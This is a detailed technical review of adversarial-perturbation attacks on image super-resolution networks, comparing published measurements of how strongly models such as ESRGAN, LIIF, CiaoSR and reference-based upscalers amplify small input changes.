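The Lipschitz constant, Lip(f), is the largest gain between any two possible inputs. The other constants depend on the images, how they are downscaled and a preset upper limit on W, but not on the upscaler. As W approaches zero, Lip(f) must grow without limit.

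The proof follows the stripes example. For some inputs, there are two groups of plausible originals at least β apart. If W is small, the upscaler must produce outputs close to both groups from inputs close to the same y. These inputs are within a multiple of √W of each other, but their outputs are nearly β apart.

A network can produce natural-looking outputs without a high gain. In an example from the appendix of Ohayon and colleagues' paper, the true value is a random number with variance 1, and the input is that number plus noise with variance 1. Dividing the input by √2 gives outputs with exactly the right distribution, with a gain of 0.71. But these outputs are not related to the inputs in the way the true values are. When Ohayon and colleagues trained a network to match that relationship too, its output zigzagged up and down as the input rose.

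The theorem does not predict how fragile a particular upscaler is, because it does not give the values of its constants. It also concerns the worst pair of inputs, which could be rare. To test ordinary images, Ohayon and colleagues ran the 2019 attack with a budget of 1/255 on fourteen fourfold upscalers and averaged the gain over the DIV2K test set. They repeated the test with three ways of degrading the images. Models whose input-output pairs looked more like real ones tended to have a higher average gain.

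The main plots omit the models furthest from this trend, which appear in the appendix. These exceptions need not contradict the theorem, because under it a model can be both fragile and unconvincing. The models also differ in architecture and training data, so the plots alone cannot show that realism caused the higher gain. ESRGAN and RRDB are a cleaner comparison because they differ only in training. Choi and colleagues had already suggested in 2019 that ESRGAN is more vulnerable because training with a discriminator favours sharp textures, so the network also turns small perturbations into texture.

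The theorem does not cover upscalers that use random numbers, including diffusion models. *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones* (2022), an earlier paper from the same group, proved that only a method that samples at random from the plausible originals can be both perfectly natural and perfectly consistent with its input. It also found that random methods can reduce the conflict between natural appearance and robustness. A diffusion upscaler therefore does not need a very high gain, though it may still have one.

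### How much amplification is necessary

The theorems set lower limits on gain, and several measurements suggest that the gains of existing networks are well above them. In 2020, Choi and colleagues trained the smaller version of EDSR with an extra loss that makes its internal features less variable. Attacks did less damage as the weight on this loss increased. The table shows how much accuracy on clean inputs fell, measured against the true photographs.

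| Weight on the extra loss | PSNR without an attack (dB) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27.54 |
| 0.1 | 27.53 |
| 1 | 27.28 |
| 10 | 26.41 |

A weight of 1 increased the typical error by about 3 per cent, and a weight of 10 by about 14 per cent. Some of the sensitivity could therefore be removed with little added error, but removing more of it increased the error substantially. The robustness gains may be overstated because the gradient attack in these tests took small equal steps.

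Another sign of excess gain is that LIIF amplifies perturbations even when it barely enlarges an image. Huang and colleagues attacked LIIF on B100 and then enlarged the images by a factor of 1.01, which leaves very little missing detail to restore. The output PSNR was 27.10 dB, against 38.36 dB for the input, an amplification factor of about 3.7. LIIF uses the same encoder features at every enlargement factor, so the gain it learned for larger factors probably remains at small ones.

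### How damage spreads across the image

Each output pixel of a convolutional network depends on a wide area of the input. With typical 3 by 3 filters, each layer can spread the effect of a change one pixel further in each direction. Bicubic interpolation spreads it only two pixels in total in each direction.

In their partial attack, Choi and colleagues perturb only the centre of the image and measure how far the damage spreads into the surrounding border. For the Set5 images, this border is about 20 pixels wide in the small input image. About twenty typical convolutional layers would carry a change across it. All eight networks have more than thirty convolutional layers, though some of these may not use neighbouring pixels.

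ESRGAN's outer region fell below 30 dB in 17 of 18 settings (six budgets on three test sets), all except the smallest budget, 1/255, on Set5. In those 17, the typical error was more than 8 levels in a region that the attacker had not touched. The other models degraded less, and every model did much better than under the ordinary attack.

The models ranked in the same order as under the ordinary attack, and Choi and colleagues conclude that differences in spread explain the differences in vulnerability. The ranking is weak evidence for this, because a network that amplifies strongly would probably do so both at the perturbed pixels and further away, which would produce the same order. ESRGAN and RRDB also have identical layers, so their perturbations can travel equally far. ESRGAN's greater damage must therefore come from how strongly its weights amplify the change along the way.

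Damage also seems heaviest near the perturbed area. When Choi and colleagues perturbed only the face in a portrait, with a budget of 16/255, the strong artefacts outside the mask appeared around the edge of the face.

Depth may increase the gain as well as the reach. If each of thirty layers multiplied a pattern by only 1.1, the total gain would be about 17. The 2020 study offers some indirect support, because the extra loss worked much less well on the first layer than on the last layer before the network enlarges the image. Choi and colleagues suggest that small perturbations survive the first layer and grow in later ones. They also suggest that a single layer may be too simple to learn the less variable features the loss is meant to produce.

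### The robustness index

In 2019, Choi and colleagues also looked for a way to measure vulnerability without running an attack. They adapted CLEVER, a method that Weng and colleagues had developed for classifiers, as follows:

1. Add random noise of up to 1/255 per pixel to the clean input.
2. Compute the gradient of the distance between the noisy and clean outputs.
3. Add up the absolute values of all the gradient's entries.
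4. Repeat this for 1,024 random samples and keep the largest sum.

The result is the robustness index. Despite its name, a higher value means a more vulnerable model. Multiplying the sum in step 3 by ε gives the approximate damage from a single FGSM step.

On BSD100, the index correlated strongly with the damage from the ordinary attack at a budget of 1/255. ESRGAN had the highest indices and the lowest output PSNRs, while the smaller EDSR and CARN were similar on both measures. Within each model, images with higher indices also tended to be more vulnerable. The correlation held at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255.

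This correlation shows that the slope near the clean image is a good guide to the damage after 50 steps, but it is little evidence of what causes the vulnerability. The index measures how steeply the output distance rises near the clean image. The attack follows that same slope, and PSNR measures how far the output has moved as a result. With a small budget, the index and PSNR would therefore agree whether the steep slope came from the architecture, the training loss or the image.

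The index is not a guarantee, because a sample of 1,024 points is tiny in a space with tens of thousands of dimensions and may miss the steepest slope. Computing the index also takes about twenty times as many gradient computations as a 50-step attack.

Huang and colleagues used the index to test a retrained LIIF. Fine-tuning on 8,000 clean images and 100 attacked ones lowered the index from 0.1645 to 0.1225, while fine-tuning on the clean images alone left it at 0.1642. Accuracy on clean images rose very slightly in both cases. This is further evidence that some of the network's gain serves no purpose, but their comparison does not include the retrained model's performance under attack.

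### Are high frequencies responsible?

A common explanation is that upscalers handle high frequencies badly and attacks exploit this by adding them. Huang and colleagues argue this and support it by measuring the share of high frequencies in clean and attacked inputs. They also tested whether SIAGT's extra loss term raises this share. They attacked LIIF with a budget of 8/255, and the PSNRs are for fourfold enlargement.

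| Test set | High-frequency share, clean input | Attacked | Attacked with extra term | Output PSNR (dB), attacked | Output PSNR (dB), with extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set5 | 16.56% | 18.64% | 18.97% | 19.07 | 19.05 |
| Set14 | 37.26% | 39.06% | 39.39% | 17.50 | 17.50 |
| B100 | 32.03% | 34.63% | 34.96% | 16.70 | 16.62 |
| Urban100 | 40.75% | 42.18% | 42.52% | 15.84 | 16.15 |

The attack raised the high-frequency share on every test set, but only by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points. The clean images differ from one another by far more. Attacked Set5 images have less than half the high-frequency share of clean Urban100 images, so a high share cannot by itself explain the damage.

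In a small experiment on the same question, the extra term raised the high-frequency share on all four test sets but hardly changed the damage on three of them and slightly reduced it on Urban100. The sampling test on LIIF does not fit the explanation well either, since measuring damage at points in smooth areas produced a stronger attack than measuring it in detailed areas.

These figures do not completely rule out a role for high frequencies. They describe the whole attacked image, and the perturbation is only a small part of it, so even a perturbation made entirely of high frequencies might shift the share by only a few points. Measuring the spectrum of the perturbation on its own would be more informative. Confining equally large perturbations to different frequency bands and comparing the damage would be better still.

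An upscaler should leave broad areas of brightness roughly as they are, so its gain for low frequencies should be close to 1. Fine patterns lose the most contrast when an image is shrunk, so restoring them requires the most amplification. High-gain patterns are therefore likely to be fine, but most fine patterns need not have a high gain. Random noise is also mostly high-frequency, but it lacks the particular arrangement that the attack finds.

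### What the artefacts look like

In the 2019 study, most of the attacked networks filled their outputs with patterns that Choi and colleagues compare to fingerprints. One would expect such stripes from a network that exaggerates differences between neighbouring pixels, as the toy upscaler does with its alternating pattern. ESRGAN's output looked worse, with damage throughout the image.

The artefacts are not always so obvious. Ohayon and colleagues attacked SwinIR-GAN, a transformer model trained with a discriminator, using a perturbation budget of 1/255. The output changed considerably, but a viewer who saw only that output might still take it for a valid enlargement.

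In their 2020 study, Choi and colleagues examined the features of the smaller EDSR, averaged over the channels, just before the network enlarges the image. On a clean input, the features were strongest along edges. Under the feature disruptive attack with a budget of 8/255, the network amplified both the edges and the perturbation, and the feature values spread over a wider range. In the version trained with the extra loss, the features were less concentrated on edges, and the attack changed their distribution much less.

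This is consistent with the network strengthening sharp local changes whether or not they belong to the picture. However, the illustration covers only one architecture, and its attack is designed to disturb internal features. Repeating the comparison with I-FGSM, which targets only the output, would be a fairer test.

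## How the damage grows with the size of the perturbation and the upscaling factor

As the perturbation budget rises, the damage at first grows faster than the perturbation and then levels off. The upscaling factor matters less. In the arbitrary-scale models that researchers have attacked, most of the damage already occurs at twofold enlargement.

### Damage at five budgets

The fullest figures date from 2025, when Huang and colleagues ran SIAGT, their attack on sampled points of the output, against LIIF at five budgets. These are the results for B100 at fourfold enlargement, with the typical errors worked out from the PSNRs:

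| Budget | Input PSNR (dB) | Output PSNR (dB) | Input error (levels) | Output error (levels) | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 54.75 | 35.77 | 0.47 | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| 2/255 | 49.15 | 27.14 | 0.89 | 11.2 | 12.6 |
| 4/255 | 43.77 | 20.36 | 1.65 | 24.5 | 14.8 |
| 8/255 | 38.36 | 16.62 | 3.08 | 37.6 | 12.2 |
| 16/255 | 32.52 | 14.63 | 6.03 | 47.3 | 7.8 |

Doubling the smallest budget multiplied the input error by 1.9 and the output error by 2.7. Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 again roughly doubled the input error but increased the output error by only a quarter. The amplification factor peaked at a budget of 4/255 for all five enlargement factors in the experiment, from 2 to 30.

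If LIIF were exactly linear, the amplification factor would be about the same in every row, because a larger budget would only scale up the same perturbation. A made-up example shows how a network can produce a peak instead. Suppose part of a network leaves the output unchanged until a pattern's strength passes 1 level, then adds 20 levels to the output for each further level, up to a maximum of 60. Patterns of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels then change the output by 0, 20, 60 and 60 levels, so the amplification factors are 0, 10, 15 and 7.5.

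Real upscalers contain many units that stay at zero until their input crosses a threshold, so a stronger perturbation can switch on parts of the network that a weaker one leaves off. The 2019 study by Choi and colleagues offers some independent support for this. They computed their robustness index, the steepest slope of the damage among random points near an image, at budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, and it rose with the budget. In a linear network the index would have stayed the same, because the slope depends only on the perturbation's direction, not its size. The upscalers they tested must therefore become more sensitive a short way from the clean image.

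Part of the early rise may instead come from the attack. SIAGT's extra loss term rewards colour differences between neighbouring points. At the smallest budgets, most of those differences come from edges already in the picture, so part of the perturbation may sharpen them.

The levelling-off is harder to explain. Artefacts stop growing once their pixels reach black or white, but the image as a whole is far from that limit. Turning every pixel black or white, whichever is further from its clean value, would cause an error of at least 127.5 levels, or a PSNR of at most about 6 dB. The error here is 47 levels, so either a few areas have reached black and white while the rest has hardly changed, or the whole network responds less to strong patterns. A map of the error at each budget would distinguish between the two.

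In 2019, Choi and colleagues plotted similar curves for their eight networks and for bicubic interpolation, with perturbation budgets up to 32/255. Input and output quality both fell as the budget rose. The learned models' outputs lost far more quality than their inputs did, but the outputs of bicubic interpolation did not. This is expected, because bicubic interpolation has fixed weights that limit how much it can amplify a perturbation.

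### How large the budgets really were

The budgets in the table are probably half their nominal size. LIIF's pixel values run from −1 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 is only 4 brightness levels on the usual 0–255 scale unless the attack rescales it. A LIIF configuration in Cao_Chao's hobby project, *Local Super-Resolution Transforms for Low-Resolution Images*, confirms this range by subtracting 0.5 from each pixel value and then dividing by 0.5. Huang and colleagues' printed update rule clips the image to between −1 and 1 but does not rescale the budget.

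LIIF's high input PSNR is consistent with a halved perturbation budget but does not prove it, since the 2019 attack on EDSR used the full budget and left an even higher input PSNR.

Better evidence comes from the run in which each step was as large as the perturbation limit. After a few such steps, a pixel value can only be at its original value or at the lower or upper limit. If it is at its original value, the next step always moves it to a limit, unless its gradient is exactly zero. If the step directions were random, two thirds of the values would be at a limit at any time, and the typical (root-mean-square) change would be √(2/3), or 82 per cent, of the limit. That is 3.3 levels for a limit of 4 and 6.5 levels for a limit of 8. The measured input PSNR of 37.69 dB corresponds to 3.3 levels.

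If the directions were more consistent, more values would end at the edges of the allowed range and the typical change would be larger. A limit of 8 would produce a typical change of 3.3 levels only if about five sixths of the values were back at their original brightness when the attack stopped, which could happen only if most pixels had reversed direction together at the last step. The halved budget is therefore very likely, but it is still an inference. The code that Huang and colleagues have released on GitHub could confirm it.

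LTE, a relative of LIIF that also estimates local texture, had almost the same input PSNR as LIIF at 8/255 (38.49 dB on B100), so its budget was probably halved too. CiaoSR's budget was not halved, since its input PSNR was between 32.4 and 32.8 dB on the four test sets, close to the 32.52 dB that LIIF reached only at 16/255. The code for *CiaoSR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) draws on three other image-restoration toolkits. A different convention for pixel values would explain the gap, but the project's description does not state the range.

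For perturbations of about the same actual size, CiaoSR's amplification factor is about a third higher than LIIF's. At a nominal 8/255, CiaoSR had the lower factor, 10.5 against 12.2, but its input had changed more than LIIF's. LIIF's input changed by about as much at a nominal 16/255, where its factor was 7.8.

On B100 at a nominal 8/255, the attacks reduced EDSR to 16.14 dB and LIIF to 16.62 dB, so LIIF seems slightly more robust. But if the nominal 16/255 setting actually limited LIIF's perturbation to 8 levels, EDSR's result should be compared with LIIF's 14.63 dB at that setting, and LIIF's output error is then about 19 per cent larger than EDSR's. This does not show that LIIF is the weaker model, because the newer attack also used a better schedule of step sizes.

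On the corrected scale, a limit of one brightness level reduced LIIF's output to 27.14 dB. The typical change in that run was 0.89 of a level, so most of the perturbation would probably remain after rounding to whole levels. In the table row above it, where the true limit is half a level, rounding would remove nearly all of the perturbation.

The shape of the curve also matters when choosing a budget. A limit of 8/255 is still common. Dai and Jiang, for example, used it in 2026 to attack reference images, with 50 steps at fourfold enlargement. When the attack is on the low-resolution input, the damage to LIIF's output starts levelling off well before 8 true levels. If other upscalers behave the same way, testing only at that budget will make models look more alike than testing at 1 or 2 levels would.

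### The upscaling factor

Huang and colleagues tested how the damage depends on enlargement by upscaling attacked B100 images by different factors, with the budget fixed at a nominal 8/255. The input PSNR was 38.36 dB at every factor.

| Upscaling factor | Output PSNR (dB) | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 27.10 | 3.7 |
| 1.05 | 25.87 | 4.2 |
| 1.1 | 24.47 | 4.9 |
| 1.5 | 19.15 | 9.1 |
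| 2 | 17.28 or 17.85 | 11.3 or 10.6 |
| 4 | 16.62 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 17.07 | 11.6 |
| 18 | 17.56 | 11.0 |
| 30 | 17.75 | 10.7 |

Twofold enlargement has two values, 0.57 dB apart, because Huang and colleagues report it in two experiments. That gap is a rough guide to how much these figures can vary with the same model and budget. The values for fourfold to thirtyfold enlargement span a range only twice as wide.

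The damage hardly changes above a factor of 2 because LIIF uses the same encoder features at every factor. A higher factor mostly means reading colours from the same altered features at more closely spaced points, which samples the error more finely but barely changes its average size.

The older attack on the full output, which optimises the perturbation for each upscaling factor separately, gave a curve as flat as SIAGT's: 17.76 dB at twofold, 16.37 dB at fourfold and 16.55 dB at eightfold enlargement. This suggests that SIAGT's curve is not flat merely because the attack does not use the user's factor.

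The steep part of the curve, between 1.01 and 2, needs another explanation. When an image grows by only a pixel or so on each side, the output points shift gradually relative to the input grid, so they fall at every position between its pixels. If the second network used only the features and the coordinates, the typical error at a factor of 1.01 should be close to the error at 30, but it was about a third as large.

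The likely reason is that LIIF's second network also receives the size of the output pixel, as the test code in Cao_Chao's project shows. A pixel almost as large as an input pixel should show the average colour of its whole area, and averaging cancels fine stripes. The network may have learned to smooth its output for such pixels. It is also possible that SIAGT computed the perturbation for smaller output pixels and so missed the worst one for a factor of 1.01.

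Most of the damage therefore seems to arise when the encoder extracts features, before the image is enlarged, and the second network then passes on more or less of it depending on the pixel size. The configuration in Cao_Chao's project trains LIIF on factors up to 4. Using factors far above that range did not make the attack more damaging.

CiaoSR's curve is also flat, with 12.97 dB at twofold and 12.89 dB at thirtyfold enlargement. LTE recovers somewhat at high factors. Its output PSNR rises from 17.14 dB at fourfold to 20.42 dB at thirtyfold enlargement, which means its typical error falls by almost a third. But its LPIPS score barely improves, from 0.585 to 0.563.

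These results may not carry over to fixed-scale upscalers such as EDSR, which have separately trained weights for each upscaling factor. A network trained for eightfold enlargement has to supply more missing detail than one trained for twofold, and could therefore learn a higher gain. The 2019 study tested only fourfold models, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

### How visible the change to the input is

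Papers in this field usually call the perturbation imperceptible and cite an input PSNR above 30 dB. Any attack limited to 8 levels per pixel exceeds that threshold automatically, and even LIIF's inputs at a nominal 16/255 have a PSNR of 32.52 dB.

A high PSNR also does not guarantee that a change is hard to see. In an image of 89 by 110 pixels, the average size of the B100 inputs, brightening one square of 10 by 10 pixels by 75 levels gives a PSNR of 30.5 dB, but anyone would notice the square. Attacks with a per-pixel limit cannot do this, and their changes are faint because of that limit rather than the PSNR.

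Huang and colleagues also scored the attacked inputs with a measure of just-noticeable difference, where higher values mean more detectable changes. The scores for the five budgets were 1.13, 1.38, 2.20, 3.81 and 7.12. Huang and colleagues give neither the formula nor the threshold for visibility, and cite encyclopaedia articles on colour difference and just-noticeable difference. A common rule of thumb puts the threshold at about 2.3 on the most widely used scale of colour difference. If they used that scale, the perturbation becomes noticeable between a nominal 4/255 and 8/255, below the budget that researchers usually treat as safe. However, the threshold applies to plain patches of colour seen side by side, and fine noise on a detailed photograph is harder to spot.

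They conclude from these scores that the attack's visibility depends only on the budget, not on the loss function. Their evidence is that adding SIAGT's extra loss term barely changed the scores (3.79 against 3.81 at 8/255). But the term also barely changed the perturbation's measurable properties, raising the share of high frequencies in the attacked image by only a third of a percentage point. A loss designed to hide the perturbation in textured areas could make a much larger difference.

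The LPIPS distance between clean and attacked inputs is low for LIIF (0.037) and LTE (0.042) but about three times as high for CiaoSR (0.118), as one would expect if CiaoSR's inputs had the larger perturbation budget. The inputs that did the most damage were therefore also the most altered, so visibility results for LIIF do not apply to them.

The only direct evidence from viewers is the survey of sixty people, who showed no clear preference between the clean and attacked inputs but mostly preferred the clean upscaled images. They still chose the attacked upscaled image in 12.16 per cent of answers, which is surprisingly high given how heavy the damage was on average. Either some participants answered carelessly or a few of the ten pairs showed little damage.

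Huang and colleagues do not state the budget or the model behind the survey images. If they used LIIF at its standard setting, participants saw changes of at most 4 levels, and the survey provides no evidence about changes of 8 levels. Participants also judged only quality, so their answers would not reveal faint noise that they saw but did not mind. A stricter test would show people pairs of small images, some identical and some with one image attacked, and ask whether the two differ. It would use several true budgets and show the images at both normal and magnified size.

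## Which upscaling models are damaged most

Among models attacked under the same conditions, ESRGAN is damaged by far the most, probably because its training favours realistic texture. The evidence that larger networks are more vulnerable is weaker. Few or no direct measurements exist for several newer designs, including diffusion upscalers.

### Eight networks under the same attack

In 2019, Choi and colleagues ran their 50-step attack on eight networks at fourfold enlargement. These are the results for BSD100 at a budget of 8/255, with the most damaged model first and the typical errors worked out from the PSNRs:

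| Model | Parameters (millions) | Convolutional layers | Discriminator used in training | Output PSNR (dB) | Output error (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESRGAN | 16.7 | 351 | yes | 9.57 | 85 |
| RRDB | 16.7 | 351 | no | 14.59 | 48 |
| 4PP-EUSR | 6.3 | 95 | yes | 15.02 | 45 |
| RCAN | 15.6 | 815 | no | 15.89 | 41 |
| EDSR | 43.1 | 69 | no | 16.14 | 40 |
| EDSR-baseline | 1.5 | 37 | no | 19.19 | 28 |
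| CARN | 1.1 | 34 | no | 19.40 | 27 |
| CARN-M | 0.3 | 43 | no | 26.66 | 12 |

The pixel error between ESRGAN's attacked and clean outputs is 85 levels, which is about the error between two unrelated photographs with the same average brightness if each has a standard deviation of 60 levels in its pixel values.

Choi and colleagues give no figures for bicubic interpolation. Its output lost no more quality than its input, which stays above 30 dB at this budget, so its output PSNR was probably about 30 dB or higher, better than that of any of the eight networks.

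The table doesn't adjust for how much the attack changed each model's input. Adjusting for this would probably widen the gaps between models, since attacks on more robust models tend to change the input more.

### Training for realistic texture

ESRGAN and RRDB have the same layers and number of parameters, but ESRGAN's output error is 1.8 times as large. This is the clearest evidence that training for realistic texture makes an upscaler more vulnerable.

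The comparison does not show which part of that training is responsible. The discriminator, the loss on image features and the lower weight on pixel error could each have raised the network's gain. Training a third copy with the feature loss but no discriminator would help separate their effects. The comparison also uses only one trained copy of each network, though a 5 dB gap is too large to dismiss as chance.

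Choi and colleagues go further and conclude that both models trained with a discriminator degrade more than the others. Their BSD100 figures do not quite support this, because RRDB did slightly worse than 4PP-EUSR. Still, 4PP-EUSR did worse than EDSR, even though EDSR has nearly seven times as many parameters, so training 4PP-EUSR for realism may well have made it somewhat less robust.

### Are larger networks weaker?

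Choi and colleagues also found that damage tends to increase with the number of parameters and layers. Across the eight models, the rank correlation with damage is about 0.73 for parameters and 0.78 for layers, where 1 would mean identical rankings. These correlations are high, but the models come from only five design families, so they provide fewer than eight independent observations.

There are also clear exceptions. EDSR has by far the most parameters but comes fifth in the table. RCAN has twelve times as many layers as EDSR and about a third of its parameters, yet their output errors are almost equal.

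Comparing models within a family removes some of the other differences. EDSR has 29 times as many parameters as EDSR-baseline, and its output error is 1.4 times as large. EDSR is both deeper and wider, so this pair cannot separate the effects of depth and width. CARN has less than four times as many parameters as CARN-M, but its error is 2.3 times as large. CARN also has fewer layers, 34 against 43, so in this pair the deeper network is damaged less. In both pairs the model with more parameters is damaged more, but how much more differs widely.

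Accuracy is another possible confounder. Larger networks usually restore more detail, and restoring faint detail requires gain, so size might matter only because it lets a network learn a higher gain. The eight models differ in size, depth, accuracy and training all at once, so no calculation can separate these explanations. A better experiment would be to train a single design at several depths and widths on the same data, with several copies of each version, and measure the accuracy and damage of each copy.

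### A second ranking, on real photographs

Yue, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Real-World Image Super-Resolution against Adversarial Attacks*, removed one of these differences by training seven upscalers on the same data. They used RealSR, a set of image pairs taken by changing the lens's focal length. Its small images contain real camera blur and noise, unlike those in most earlier training sets, which were made by shrinking larger photographs.

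The attack took 10 steps. The figures are PSNRs in decibels at fourfold enlargement, measured against the true photograph:

| Model | No attack | Budget 1/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRResNet | 29.12 | 28.17 | 20.23 | 15.69 |
| LP-KPN | 29.13 | 28.16 | 20.40 | 16.12 |
| RRDB | 29.22 | 28.19 | 21.43 | 16.12 |
| RCAN | 29.34 | 28.43 | 20.26 | 16.25 |
| EDSR | 29.22 | 28.47 | 21.09 | 16.77 |
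| CDC | 29.33 | 28.37 | 23.05 | 18.98 |
| CARN | 28.94 | 28.72 | 24.86 | 20.06 |

Four of these models were also in the 2019 study, and at 8/255 they rank in the same order, with RRDB worst, followed by RCAN, EDSR and CARN. At 4/255, however, RRDB does better than RCAN and EDSR, so a ranking at one budget may not hold at another, particularly for models less than 1 dB apart.

SRResNet is evidence against a simple relationship between model size and damage. It was the most damaged of the seven models at 8/255, but its usual version has about 1.5 million parameters, roughly as many as EDSR-baseline. Ledig and colleagues introduced it as a network trained for pixel accuracy. The size comparison is approximate because Yue and colleagues do not list the sizes of the versions they trained.

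Accuracy does not explain the ranking either. CDC and RCAN are almost equally accurate without an attack, but at 8/255 CDC's score is 2.7 dB higher. If that result is right, a network can be as accurate as RCAN without being as fragile. But at 1/255 CDC lost more than EDSR, and it did better only at larger budgets. The damage to CDC may level off early, or ten steps may be too few to find its worst perturbations. Rerunning the attack with more steps would show which.

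LP-KPN and CDC were designed for real camera images. LP-KPN predicts a separate small filter for each pixel, and CDC handles flat areas, edges and corners in separate parts of the network. LP-KPN was among the most damaged models, so designing an upscaler for real photographs or training it on them does not reliably protect it.

None of the seven used a discriminator in training, so their results reveal little about Real-ESRGAN, one of the best-known upscalers for everyday photographs. Real-ESRGAN combines the RRDB architecture with a discriminator and trains on images with added blur, noise and compression. ESRGAN's result suggests that it would be fragile, but training on noisy images might help it suppress some perturbations. There seems to be no published measurement of Real-ESRGAN at 8/255.

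### Arbitrary-scale models

Most of the arbitrary-scale models that Huang and colleagues attacked in 2025 suffered similar damage. At fourfold enlargement on B100, the output PSNR was 16.13 dB for LMF, 16.62 dB for LIIF, 17.14 dB for LTE and 17.40 dB for A-LIIF. CiaoSR, which uses attention, fell to 12.35 dB, but the real perturbation budget for its input was probably twice that for LIIF's, so the two results are not comparable.

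The ranking of models by damage changes with the enlargement factor. At twofold, A-LIIF was the least damaged of the four comparable models, at 18.74 dB. At thirtyfold, it was level with LMF as the most damaged, at about 17.2 dB, while LTE had risen to 20.42 dB. Huang and colleagues do not report how much the attack changed the inputs of A-LIIF and LMF, and small differences between these models therefore mean little.

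### Attacks through a reference picture

Some upscalers take a reference picture as a second input and copy texture from the parts of it that resemble parts of the small image. In *RefSR-Adv*, Dai and Jiang perturbed only the reference picture, using 50 PGD steps and a budget of 8/255.

Dai and Jiang attacked four models. TTSR and DATSR are transformers, MASA is a convolutional network, and SSMTF uses Mamba, which reads the image as a sequence and keeps a compact summary of what it has read so far. On the CUFED5 test set, DATSR's score against the true photograph fell by 10.64 dB, SSMTF's by 9.25 dB, MASA's by 4.96 dB and TTSR's by 3.56 dB, from 25.40 to 21.84 dB. The order was the same at perturbation budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 16/255.

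The two transformers come first and last, so the type of architecture does not decide the result. Dai and Jiang's explanation is that TTSR and MASA shrink the reference before matching it. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels and so removes much of a fine perturbation, while DATSR and SSMTF use the reference at full resolution. This is plausible, but they did not test it by adding a shrinking step to DATSR or removing the one in TTSR.

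DATSR and SSMTF are also more accurate on clean inputs, and may rely more on the reference. To study this, Dai and Jiang used references with five levels of similarity to the small image. With the least similar references, DATSR's loss shrank from 10.64 to 8.63 dB, mostly because the less helpful reference made its clean output worse. Its attacked output improved only from 17.12 to 17.56 dB. An attacker can therefore do nearly as much damage to DATSR's output with a poor reference as with a good one.

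Gaussian noise in the reference image, at the same nominal budget, caused a loss of at most 0.20 dB in any of the four models, so ordinary noise does not explain the damage. The attack could have been stronger, since doubling its steps to 100 raised DATSR's loss to 12.00 dB.

### Realism losses in the reference models

Dai and Jiang attacked two versions of each model. One was trained only for pixel accuracy, and the other was also trained with a discriminator and a loss that compares image features. The two versions therefore differ in the same way as RRDB and ESRGAN.

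The drop in PSNR is a poor basis for this comparison, because the versions trained for pixel accuracy start from higher clean scores. A better one is an estimate of the error that the attack added. If the attack's error is unrelated to the upscaler's own, their squares add, so

added error = √(attacked error² − clean error²).

For SSMTF with realism losses, the clean error is 10.0 levels and the attacked error 29.0 levels, so the attack added about 27.2 levels. The results for all four models on CUFED5 are:

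| Model | PSNR drop with realism losses (dB) | PSNR drop without (dB) | Added error with realism losses (levels) | Added error without (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTSR | 3.56 | 3.44 | 15.4 | 12.5 |
| MASA | 4.96 | 2.80 | 21.8 | 10.4 |
| DATSR | 10.64 | 10.14 | 34.0 | 29.3 |
| SSMTF | 9.25 | 9.46 | 27.2 | 26.0 |

Realism losses doubled the added error for MASA, raised it by about a fifth for TTSR and DATSR, and barely changed it for SSMTF. This supports the result from ESRGAN and RRDB, but the size of the effect depends on the model.

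By PSNR drop, SSMTF seems to reverse the pattern on all three test sets. In added error, however, the reversal disappears on CUFED5, and the two versions differ by less than 1 per cent on the other two test sets. The reversal therefore probably doesn't need the explanation Dai and Jiang suggest, which is that Mamba's running summary lets small errors accumulate when the model is trained for strict pixel accuracy, and that realism losses dampen this.

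### Transformers and Mamba models without a reference

The reference attack does not show how these designs respond to changes in the low-resolution input, which determines the layout of the scene and passes through different parts of the network.

There is little direct evidence on transformers. In their 2023 review, Mohus and Li found only three papers on attacking upscalers, about 3 per cent of those they covered. Ohayon and colleagues attacked SwinIR-GAN the same year and changed its output considerably with a budget of only 1/255, so attention does not make an upscaler immune. There seems to be no published comparison of SwinIR with convolutional upscalers at 8/255, and no published attack on the low-resolution input of a Mamba upscaler.

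*The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution* reports that SwinIR was also the easiest model to corrupt with AdvSR, the attack hidden in an upscaler's weights. An attacker adds AdvSR during training, and a network that is easy to train this way does not necessarily amplify small changes in its input.

Deblurring offers a closer comparison, because blur weakens fine detail much as shrinking does, and a network has to amplify what remains. Agnihotri, Gandikota and colleagues (2023), in *On the unreasonable vulnerability of transformers for image restoration*, attacked Restormer, a transformer, and two simplified networks derived from it. They used 1,111 blurred photographs and a budget of about 8/255. These are the PSNRs against the sharp photographs:

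| Model | No attack (dB) | 5 PGD steps (dB) | 20 PGD steps (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restormer | 31.99 | 11.41 | 7.58 |
| Baseline network | 32.48 | 10.15 | 7.85 |
| NAFNet | 32.87 | 10.27 | 5.95 |

Restormer's typical error rose from about 6 levels to more than 100. This result gives no reason to expect transformers to be more robust than convolutional networks in image restoration, as some studies had found them to be in image classification. It also shows that a short attack can be misleading, because Restormer looked more robust than the Baseline network after 5 steps but slightly less robust after 20.

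Small design choices can matter as much as the type of network. Agnihotri and colleagues took a network midway between Baseline and NAFNet and replaced its smooth activation function, GELU, with ReLU, which sets every negative value to zero. After 20 attack steps, the PSNR was 10.29 dB with ReLU and 5.72 dB with GELU. However, the GELU version hardly deblurred even clean images, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of ReLU.

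### Diffusion upscalers

No published attack seems to target the low-resolution input of a diffusion upscaler. Dai and Jiang left out diffusion models that use a reference picture, because random denoising differs from the fixed mapping in the models they attacked. A model with random outputs may still strongly amplify a perturbation, so only measurements, which are difficult to make, can show how vulnerable diffusion upscalers are.

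The model's random noise is one difficulty for the attacker. An attacker can fix the noise and compute an ordinary gradient, but the resulting perturbation may work only with that noise, and the user's program will normally draw new noise. To find a perturbation that works with most noise samples, the attacker has to average the gradient over several samples at each attack step.

The noise also complicates the scoring. Suppose two runs on the same clean input differ by 10 levels, and a clean run and an attacked run with different noise differ by 14. If the two sources of difference are unrelated, the attack accounts for √(14² − 10²), or about 10 levels, not 14.

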